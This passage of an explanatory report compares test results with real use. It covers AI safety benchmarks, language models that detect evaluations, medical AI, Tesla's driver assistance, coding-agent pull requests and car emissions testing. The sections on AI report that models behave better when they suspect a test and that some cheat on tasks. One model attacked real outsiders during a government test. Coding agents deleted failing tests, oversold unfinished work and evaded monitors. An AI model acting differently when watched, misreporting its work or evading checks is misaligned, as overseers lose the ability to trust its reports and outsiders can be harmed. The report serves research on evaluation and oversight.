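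Rankings were stable at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, but one model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine of the 13 places, depending on the combination of prompts and scoring. The benchmarks agreed more about some harms than others. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, their average agreement was 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy, where harmful answers are harder to define.

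Differences in how judges mark answers are a rival explanation for many gaps between published safety scores. HarmEval marked 57% of answers unsafe and JailbreakBench 20%, each with its own prompts and methods. Much of that gap could come from a judge that marks answers unsafe more readily, rather than from prompts that are harder to refuse. Marking is a less convincing explanation of the fine-tuning results, because Fraser and colleagues used the same judge before and after fine-tuning.

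The study also does not show that conditions of use matter less than scoring. All five prompt sets contain harmful requests in categories drawn from AI companies' usage policies, and each model answered each prompt once. The 9.9 points are the effect of replacing one such set with another. Replacing single prompts with a persistent user or a three-hour conversation might have a much larger effect.

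### Models that notice the test

Because of evaluation awareness, a test could have realistic users, long conversations and a reliable judge and still mislead.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can count how often that text mentions a test. AISI published its latest findings in December 2026 in a post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, and a technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

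Anthropic's November 2026 report on Mythos 5.2 gives a lower figure for a stricter measure. An automated investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activity links awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) quotes the results: 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

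The 96% and the 43% measure different things. A model can consider that it might be in a test and dismiss the idea, or believe it is in one and act no differently. cheema complains that even with the 43%, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much, which is what a reader most needs to know.

Models can learn to notice that they are being tested without being trained to do so. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined a period of capabilities training for o3, before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over that period, although the training included no tasks of that kind. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation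 awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. These models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026).

This kind of reasoning is much rarer in real use. In samples of production traffic, OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03% of ChatGPT turns and 0.01% of conversations with its coding agent. The models and units differ from those in the o3 figures, so comparing the two doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much rarer it is.

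Counts of stated awareness may also be too low, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave and found almost no stated awareness in most of them. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing out their steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

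*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) warns that a detector trained to recognise awareness from a model's internal activity may respond to the format of a prompt instead. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment, because the model's responses mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer considered its tests reliable.

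### Raising and suppressing awareness

To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. The simplest way is to tell the model that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried this on a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's cheating hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

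The formula for the bias can include awareness of being tested as one more condition. Suppose Fable 5.2 cheated on 7% of the tasks it believed were tests and 34% of the others. If it recognized half the tasks in an evaluation as tests and never mistook a real task for one, its cheating rate would be 20.5% in the evaluation and 34% in real use.

Those rates come from one task and one added line. peralice picked the line as the most telling of the changes tried in an earlier post, and calls the result very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws. It may have learned to recognise planted temptations specifically. If so, tests built around them would miss a good deal of cheating.

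Telling a model that it is in a test doesn't always matter. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, an OpenAI study that also compares tests with production, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found no significant change when they told agents only that they were in an evaluation. When they also told agents what the evaluation was for, success rates rose substantially if the stated purpose was correct and fell substantially if it was wrong.

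A model's behavior can also depend on what it thinks a test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates reasoning in which a model thinks the user is testing its abilities from reasoning in which it thinks the user is testing its limits. According to the conference abstract, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought its abilities were being tested. A single count of "aware" responses would mix these two groups, and their effects could partly cancel out.

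Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't reliably remove its awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model that produces a planted marker, a distinctive piece of output, when it takes a prompt to be an evaluation. Telling the model that the prompt was *not* an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment worked much less well, perhaps because people can evaluate deployed models too.

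Other experiments change the model's internal activity instead of the prompt. In *steering*, researchers find a pattern of activity that goes with awareness of a test, then add or subtract it while the model works. Abdelnabi and Salem used steering in an early study, *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, to examine how this awareness affects compliance with harmful requests. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, reported its finding that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it.

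These results suggest that models behave well because they detect a test, but there is another possible explanation. The pattern a researcher subtracts to remove test awareness may overlap with the activity that makes a model refuse. If so, subtracting it will reduce refusals directly, whether or not the model detects a test.

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They studied the open reasoning model QwQ-32B and three versions of another, OLMo 3. In each, they looked for neurons, the network's individual units, that behaved differently in sentences about being in a test than in the rest of the model's reasoning. They then held the 5,000 most distinctive neurons at their average level for the other sentences. Stated awareness of being tested fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending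 on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less. Doing the same to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

In QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs with no mention of a test. Sentences about tests accounted for only 4 to 10% of the drop. When Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that supports refusal, stated awareness of testing stayed low and about half of the lost refusals returned.

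So about half of the drop came from interfering with refusal itself. Some of the rest may be a real effect of unstated awareness, since the intervention also weakened an internal signal of awareness, if that signal is a good measure. Sentences that mention a test played a small role, which fits an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, described by Jonnalagadda (2026), in which inserting or deleting such sentences had little effect on open models. An evaluator who reads only the model's reasoning and discards the runs that mention a test would therefore probably not get a much more accurate refusal rate.

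### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse, so evaluators can't treat the failure rate in a test as a minimum for real use. A model that takes an ethical dilemma for a puzzle may try to solve the puzzle, and *Models may behave worse when eval aware*, a post about Google's Gemini, argues that alignment tests therefore often give neither an upper nor a lower limit on misbehaviour in real use. OpenAI's figures for o3 are also mixed. In one test, reasoning about oversight or grading rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs between the end of capabilities training and release, and bad behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another test, both fell almost to zero.

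A model can also be wrong about being in a simulation. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

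Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Such reasoning also preceded a real attack, so it isn't a good reason to dismiss the behaviour.

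## Test scores compared with records from real use

Unlike experiments, which isolate one condition, records from real use reflect all conditions at once, including any that nobody thought to test. They are therefore the most direct check on an official evaluation. They are also hard to interpret, because no condition is held constant and many failures go unrecorded.

### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

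Two of the best-known comparisons come from medicine and are several years old. One concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which monitors hospital patients' electronic records and raises an alarm when it calculates a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which makes the records software, also built the model. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked its predictions against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

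Wong and colleagues' main measure was the "area under the curve", the chance that the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to a randomly chosen stay without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of those patients. It raised an alarm in 18% of all stays, but only about one alarm in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

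Epic disputed the findings, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considers imprecise. Some of the fall to 0.63 may therefore come from the change in definition rather than from harder patients. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same hospital stays under both definitions.

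There is better evidence that the patients mattered too. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a follow-up study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A developer who tested it mainly at hospitals with healthier patients would get a score that was too high for hospitals with sicker patients, even if the calculation was correct. A hospital could correct for some of this favourable-conditions bias if the developer published separate results for each kind of patient.

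Doctors had usually noticed the sepsis themselves, so the model's missed alarms were less dangerous than its two-thirds miss rate suggests. This also makes the model less useful, since a hospital buys an alarm to catch what its staff overlook. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were people whom the model flagged and the doctors hadn't treated promptly with antibiotics.

### Eye photographs in Thailand

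The other case is a Google system that checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In the laboratory it was about as accurate as specialists. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then watched nurses use it in eleven Thai clinics and published what they saw in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

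The system was designed to reject any photograph too poor to grade reliably. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 photographs through it, and it rejected 21% of them. Most of the clinics had no room that staff could darken, and the light spoiled some of the pictures. Patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and time off work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue.

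An accuracy figure for graded photographs leaves the rejected ones out. Suppose the system was right about 95% of those it graded. It would then give a correct answer for 0.79 × 95%, or 75%, of all the photographs that nurses took. (Rejecting a bad photograph is still much safer than guessing.)

The diagnoses themselves remained accurate in real use. In a later study in Thailand's national screening programme, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that the system caught about 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists. The laboratory score seems to have been a fair guide to how well the system reads a good photograph, but it didn't measure how often nurses in a clinic would be able to take one.

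### Recalls and incident reports

For newer medical AI, much of the evidence comes from recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues looked at 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (about 6%) had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, and 43% of the recalls happened within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation.

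That fits the idea that limited testing misses faults, but a recall count is a crude measure of performance. A US recall can range from withdrawing a product to correcting its software on site. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Their devices may be worse, but they probably also sell more units, which gives customers more chances to find and report faults. A device can have no recalls simply because few hospitals use it.

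Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions or harm involving a navigation system for sinus surgery since its maker added AI in 2021, compared with fewer than ten in the roughly three years before. The reports are unconfirmed, and they don't show that the AI caused any of the incidents. Calculating incident rates would also require the number of operations in each period.

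### Driving into glare and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), performs when visibility is poor for its cameras. FSD handles most of the driving, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver.

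In the crashes reviewed in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD often failed to detect that glare or something in the air, such as dust, had impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA's questions revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

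NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that could lead it to seek a recall (Bloomberg, in Transport Topics). The number of vehicles covered rose from about 2.4 million to 3,203,754, according to the notice opening the new stage (NHTSA, 2026). The agency was also checking whether six more crashes had the same cause (FOX 13 Seattle, *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*).

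The US braking tests leave out low sun and poor visibility, so a car could pass them all and still crash in those conditions. The investigation covers nine crashes in a population of 3.2 million vehicles, which isn't enough information to calculate how much those conditions affect the crash rate. An analyst would also need to know how far people drove with FSD in glare and dust, and how often it crashed over the same distance in clear air.

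The true number of failures is almost certainly higher than nine, for two reasons. First, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from finding all such crashes in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Second, drivers can take over before a failure becomes a crash. If they did so in 99 out of 100 cases where FSD was blinded, nine crashes would imply about 900 failures. Because a crash record measures the car and the driver together, it can make the software look better than it is, and it would be a poor guide to how a fully driverless car would perform.

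The software has changed as well. Tesla began developing an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and would have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The crash records may therefore partly reflect software that a new Tesla no longer runs.

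### Code that passes the tests

In software, researchers can apply both the benchmark's standard and the real-world standard to the same piece of work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent writes a change to the project's code, and automated tests check whether it solves the problem. In real life, a *maintainer*, a person who looks after the project, decides whether to accept a proposed change.

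For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR recruited four maintainers from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether an AI or a person had written them. All but 31 of the changes had passed the automated tests.

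The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and this time they accepted only 68%. Their decisions were evidently somewhat arbitrary, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

The table gives the average gap between the automated score and the maintainers' verdict, counted in four ways.

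| Maintainers' standard | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Would accept the change, adjusted | 24.2 points |
| Would accept the change, unadjusted | 34.9 points |
| Change is more than 80% of the way there, unadjusted | 23.8 points |
| Would accept the change, adjusted, leading models only | 20.6 points |

About 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests, but maintainers would have accepted a little over a fifth of all attempts, or about a third after the adjustment. According to METR's summary, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass.

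The adjusted gap is reported with a decimal point, but it is less certain than that. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 human changes, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error estimates don't include. At the ends of that range, 55% and 81%, the same calculation gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which were already part of the projects. If so, 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

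Some changes were rejected because they didn't solve the problem or broke something else in the project. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 4 Opus had only a few more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected changes were faulty only in style. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on style than the Anthropic models.

Most of this gap comes from scoring, since the code is identical and only the judge changes. The test conditions may have been harder than real use, because each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from the maintainer and tries again. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the agents can do, and expects better instructions to fix many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks, and METR told them to ignore missing tests,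 which favoured the AI.

An earlier METR review of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found a wider gap on 18 larger tasks. The agent's code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, and METR staff judged none of it ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 changed lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the gap probably widens as tasks get longer. But the two studies also used different reviewers, and METR warns against a strict comparison.

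Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI pointed out in a review of coding evaluations that the tests in open-source projects check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR looked for this among changes that had failed the tests and found it in only one of 27 problems. But those problems came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests. Scores on a benchmark without that screening might understate what an agent can do.

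The newest models METR tested, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are both more than a year old. METR found weak signs that automated scores were rising 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. For current agents, the gap might have grown or nearly closed.

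### Agents that did better in real use

So far the errors have mostly made the system look better than it is in real use. In November 2026, OpenAI reported the opposite for the safety of its agents. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in safety evaluations and in production, and all six succeeded less often in the evaluations.

Hsu and Arnesen studied tests in which an agent on a long task meets something that should make it stop and think, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. The agent succeeds if it responds properly. For each kind of test, they looked for production decisions that depended on a comparable distinction, and they defined the gap as the difference between the success rates in the tests and in production. Some models did substantially worse in the tests.

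Hsu and Arnesen think the models often misunderstood what the test was for. The gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. For example, an agent that finds a locked folder during a test might decide that somebody is testing its persistence and break in, whereas at work in a real company it might ask for access.

Such a link could have another cause, since a model that misreads tests may also be worse in other ways. In the experiment described in the previous section, Hsu and Arnesen told agents either the right or the wrong objective. The experiment shows that beliefs about the objective can change the results, but not that they account for the whole gap between test and production results.

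Merely announcing an evaluation made no significant difference in that experiment, whereas peralice found that one added line sharply reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating. That line both announced a test and described the benchmark as a measure of how agents behave, which comes close to naming the objective. On that reading the two results agree, although they come from different companies' models and very different tasks.

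A simpler possible explanation for the reversed gap is that the tests were harder. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, another OpenAI paper, explains that developers choose many of their safety-test prompts because they are difficult, severe or hostile. If the warnings in the tests were subtler than those in real work, agents would do worse in the tests whether or not they believed the situations were real. Comparing similar decisions should remove some of this problem, but deciding which ones are comparable is a matter of judgement. Agents in tests may also have no user to clear up a misunderstanding, as a user in production can.

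Whichever explanation is right, a developer who took these results at face value would think its agents less safe than they are. It could also raise the scores just by making each test's purpose more obvious, without making the agents behave any better in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap directly.

### Failures the tests never included

A lower average score in tests doesn't mean the tests cover everything that can go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in new ways that the existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI suspended access to it. Such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to do something its user doesn't want.

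One cause was that models recalled their instructions less reliably as a session went on. When OpenAI trained the model specifically to recall them, it stayed within its limits for longer. OpenAI also turned the incidents into new tests, and found that a model that improved on those tests behaved more safely once it was back in use. The company added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

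The two OpenAI reports are compatible. Suppose an agent mishandles 20% of the warnings in a test and 10% of similar warnings in real use, but also deletes files in long sessions, which no test covers. The test overstates how often the agent mishandles warnings, but the agent's overall failure rate in real use could be higher or lower than 20%, depending on how often it deletes files. Hsu and Arnesen could compare only the kinds of decision that OpenAI already had tests for.

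### What 8,600 coding sessions contained

Researchers can also start from real use and look for failures there. Zhang (2026) did this in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. The study used about 8,600 sessions between coding agents and their users. About 5,000 came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's staff.

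Zhang and her colleagues looked for "overselling" and "monitor evasion". Overselling means giving a false or overconfident picture of the work, such as calling an unfinished task done. Monitor evasion means weakening checks or reviews without the user's permission. In one session, an agent that was supposed to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported with a green tick that it had converted the tests. Other agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their code, or added changes to a project's main version without authorisation.

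A language model judged every session against instructions that the team had refined by hand. It marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to undo. The table shows how often cases were marked as severe.

| Severe cases | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
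| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Zhang summarises the rate as around 2% for each behaviour, but that is true only of the public dataset. In Transluce's own sessions, a rate that rounds to 0.0% means at most one case. Pooling the two sources would give about 1.1% for each behaviour, which is not accurate for either group of users.

The same judge, with the same instructions, found severe monitor evasion in roughly 95 sessions from one source and almost none from the other. The two groups may have used different models, set different kinds of tasks or supervised their agents differently, and any of these could explain the gap. A company that wants to know its own rate can't safely assume that either source's rate applies to it.

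The figures also don't show which models behave best. Each model worked on a different, non-random part of the data, so a model that people trusted with harder jobs would look worse. Zhang warns against comparing the models for this reason.

The judge could also miss problems. The team took particular care to avoid wrongly marking sessions as severe, which usually means missing some that are. The judge also had only the transcript, so if an agent claimed that its code was finished and nothing later in the session contradicted the claim, the judge could not detect that the code failed a week later.

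The study has one clear advantage over a test because the agents were doing real work for real people and had little reason to suspect an evaluation. But it doesn't compare the agents' record with their test scores. A developer's evaluation might have predicted 2%, 20%, or nothing at all. To find out, somebody would have to test the same versions of the agents using Transluce's definitions, then weight the tasks by how often people set them.

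Few people can compare test scores with records from real use. Conversations with AI systems are private, so companies usually can't share them with academics or independent evaluators. As OpenAI acknowledged in June 2026, the best evidence about how a model behaves in use often stays with the company that built it. Outsiders can study public collections such as SWE-chat, but the people whose sessions are included may not be typical users. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with production because they work at OpenAI, and nobody outside the company can repeat their comparison without its data.

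## Why test conditions stay favourable

Test conditions often stay easy for innocent reasons. Testers need results that another laboratory can reproduce, so they tend to use a few exact conditions, as in the braking rules. Cost matters too, since a language model can play a customer at any hour, while the Carnegie Mellon team had to recruit 451 people. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Testers can't send a real child into the road in front of a car, and an AI agent with live tools can harm outsiders. Claude Mythos 5, for example, tried to attack real people during a government test. People's own conversations are the most realistic material for testing a chatbot, but they are private.

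Test conditions also stay favourable because the company whose product is being tested benefits from good results. It may pay the tester, choose the conditions or withhold poor results, and if it knows the test in advance, it can tune the product to do well on it.

A test can be easy because realistic conditions, such as rain, are expensive to simulate, or because companies benefit from favourable results. The protocol alone doesn't show which cause applies, but later results sometimes do. If companies are tuning their products to the test, the gap between test and use should grow even while the test stays the same, whereas expense alone gives it no particular reason to grow. Results should also cluster just inside any limit that carries a penalty, and change when someone else starts paying the tester. The best evidence comes from pollution testing, which officials have done for much longer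 than AI testing.

### A fuel test that stood still

Until 2017, new cars in Europe got their official fuel consumption and CO2 figures from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). This was a fixed sequence of speeds that a driver followed in a laboratory with the car's wheels on rollers. It lasted just under 20 minutes and covered 11 km. The car took 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h, stood still for about a quarter of the time, and held its top speed of 120 km/h for ten seconds. The laboratory was between 20 and 30°C, and the lights and air conditioning stayed off. Officials last updated the sequence in 1997.

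Manufacturers knew this test sequence to the second. For a given car, the speed, acceleration and gear determine how hard the engine works, so engineers knew which engine states the test would cover and could make the engine most economical in those. They could also choose technology that suited the test. A stop-start system, which switches the engine off when the car is stationary, does save fuel, but it saves more in a test with that much standing still than on a motorway commute.

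The rules also had some slack, which manufacturers could use without the car having to detect the test. The driver could stay up to 2 km/h below the prescribed speed, the tyres could be above the recommended pressure, and the manufacturer could declare a figure up to 4% lower than the one it measured.

A report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared cars' official CO2 figures with fuel records that drivers had entered on a German website (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, 2026). Cars registered in 2001 emitted 4% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and cars registered in 2016 emitted about 37% more.

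When the gap between test results and real use grows, the test results overstate the improvement. If official emissions fall by 30% while emissions on the road go from 4% to 37% above the official figure, emissions on the road fall by only about 8%.

The sequence of speeds hardly changed in those years, so its simplicity alone can't explain why the gap grew ninefold. Tuning fits the trend well, especially since the EU adopted CO2 limits for new cars in 2009 and some countries taxed cars by their official figures. But the trend doesn't show how much of the growth was due to tuning, because drivers may also have used their air conditioning more, and cars became more powerful, which makes little difference in a test with such gentle acceleration.

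### How Volkswagen's cheating differed

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. The software used clues such as the lack of steering, since the wheel hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The cars ran their full pollution controls during a test but cut them back on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the US limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were involved.

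The Volkswagen scandal involved a different pollutant from the one in the fuel figures and a different way of getting a good result. A legally tuned car behaves the same way whenever speed, load and temperature are the same, so driving the exact NEDC sequence on a private road in the same conditions would give roughly the laboratory's result. A Volkswagen with the software could give a different result, because the software responded to signs that the car was being tested.

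The two also need different remedies. Tuning improves performance in the conditions that the test samples heavily, so an analyst who knows the car's emissions in each condition can reweight them by how people drive. Reweighting doesn't help with Volkswagen's software, since emissions measured in the laboratory don't apply to any condition on the road. (The same goes for an AI model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test.)

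Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose the problem by driving three diesel cars on American roads with portable analysers on board. They reported in a 2014 study for the ICCT that the two Volkswagens emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, depending on the car and the route, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

### A new laboratory test, a road test and a fuel meter

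From September 2017, the EU began replacing the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is driven at higher speeds, with harder acceleration, and covers 23 km. According to the *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), the gap between test and real-world results had grown to around 40% by 2017, and the new test roughly halved it.

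Most of that improvement came from higher official figures. The Commission estimated that the same combustion-engine car gets a CO2 figure 21% higher under the new test. A car with an old figure of 100 g/km that emits 140 on the road would get a new figure of 121, which cuts the gap from 40% to 16% even though the car burns as much fuel as before. Buyers get a more accurate figure, and manufacturers have less to gain from features that work only at gentle speeds.

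The EU also added a road test, called Real Driving Emissions, for nitrogen oxides and fine particles. A tester drives the car with an analyser attached for 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, through towns, countryside and motorways. This test is much harder for a car's software to detect. Even so, the rules limit the temperature and altitude of the test, and at first they allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. The road test sets no limit for CO2, so the official fuel figure still comes from the laboratory.

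National authorities now also retest cars already in use to check the laboratory figures. In August 2026 the European Commission (2026) corrected one manufacturer's results after such a check, applying the deviation to every car of the same family first registered in 2024. These checks catch wrong figures, but they would not flag one that was measured correctly under unrepresentative conditions.

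The biggest change came in 2021, when new cars with a combustion engine first had to carry a meter that records how much fuel they use and how far they travel. The readings include cold mornings, traffic jams and roof boxes in the proportions that drivers meet them. The European Environment Agency's latest release, *2024 real-world CO2 emissions from cars and vans* (September 2026), covers 9.9 million vehicles registered from 2021 to 2024, after data cleaning.

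The table shows by what percentage emissions on the road exceeded the official figures. The first row is the Commission's official gap. Díaz and colleagues calculated the next two from later releases of the same data. T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, published the last row's figure in *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, which gives no comparable figure for petrol and diesel cars.

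| Cars registered in | Petrol | Diesel | Plug-in hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first sample | 23.7% | 18.1% | 252% |
| 2021, larger sample | 17.8% | 17.5% | 265% |
| 2023 | 19.4% | 18.5% | 401% |
| 2024 | | | about 500% |

Records from real use can be unrepresentative too. The gap for petrol cars probably grew slightly, although it appears to shrink between the first row and the third. The first sample had 617,194 cars, most of them from a few manufacturers, and its petrol and diesel cars were about 7% heavier than the average new car. Díaz and colleagues had 3.9 million cars from 2021 and weighted each model by its sales.

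The increase of one or two points since 2021 is weak evidence that manufacturers have begun tuning cars to the new test, because it spans only three years and the 2023 sample covers 13% of that year's new cars. The fleet averages are more worrying. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while estimated emissions on the road fell by 1%. Plug-in hybrids probably account for much of that difference.

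### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on its battery until the charge is low, and then relies mainly on a petrol or diesel engine. The laboratory measures both modes, and the official figure combines them:

official CO2 = (assumed electric share) × (CO2 in battery mode) + (1 − assumed electric share) × (CO2 in engine mode)

The *utility factor* is the share of distance that official emissions rules assume people drive on electricity in a plug-in hybrid. Officials have therefore written a mix of conditions into the rules. Suppose a car emits no CO2 on its battery and 150 g/km on its engine. If the utility factor is 80%, the car's official figure is 30 g/km. If people actually drive 30% of the distance on electricity, it emits 105 g/km, or 3.5 times as much. The European Commission found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 also emitted 3.5 times their official figure on average,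 mainly because owners charge them much less than the rules assume.

The ratio of road to test emissions has since grown. T&E reports that plug-in hybrids registered in 2024 emitted 145 g/km on the road, against 24 g/km in the test. For those registered in 2023, the figures were 138 and 28. On the road, the 2024 plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less than conventional cars. The assumed share of electric driving rises with the car's electric range, so a manufacturer can lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, even if owners don't plug in more often.

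The EU had planned to correct the utility factor in two steps. The first took effect in 2025, and the second was due on 29 November 2026. The day before, the Commission proposed postponing the second step until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. Regular updates based on real driving would follow (Potter, *EU Freezes Tougher Plug-In Hybrid Emissions Rules Until 2030*). Member states or the European Parliament can still object (Tuoi Tre News, *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030*, 2026, a Reuters story), and a committee vote is due on 8 December (LeRaffl, *Good on Paper*, 2026).

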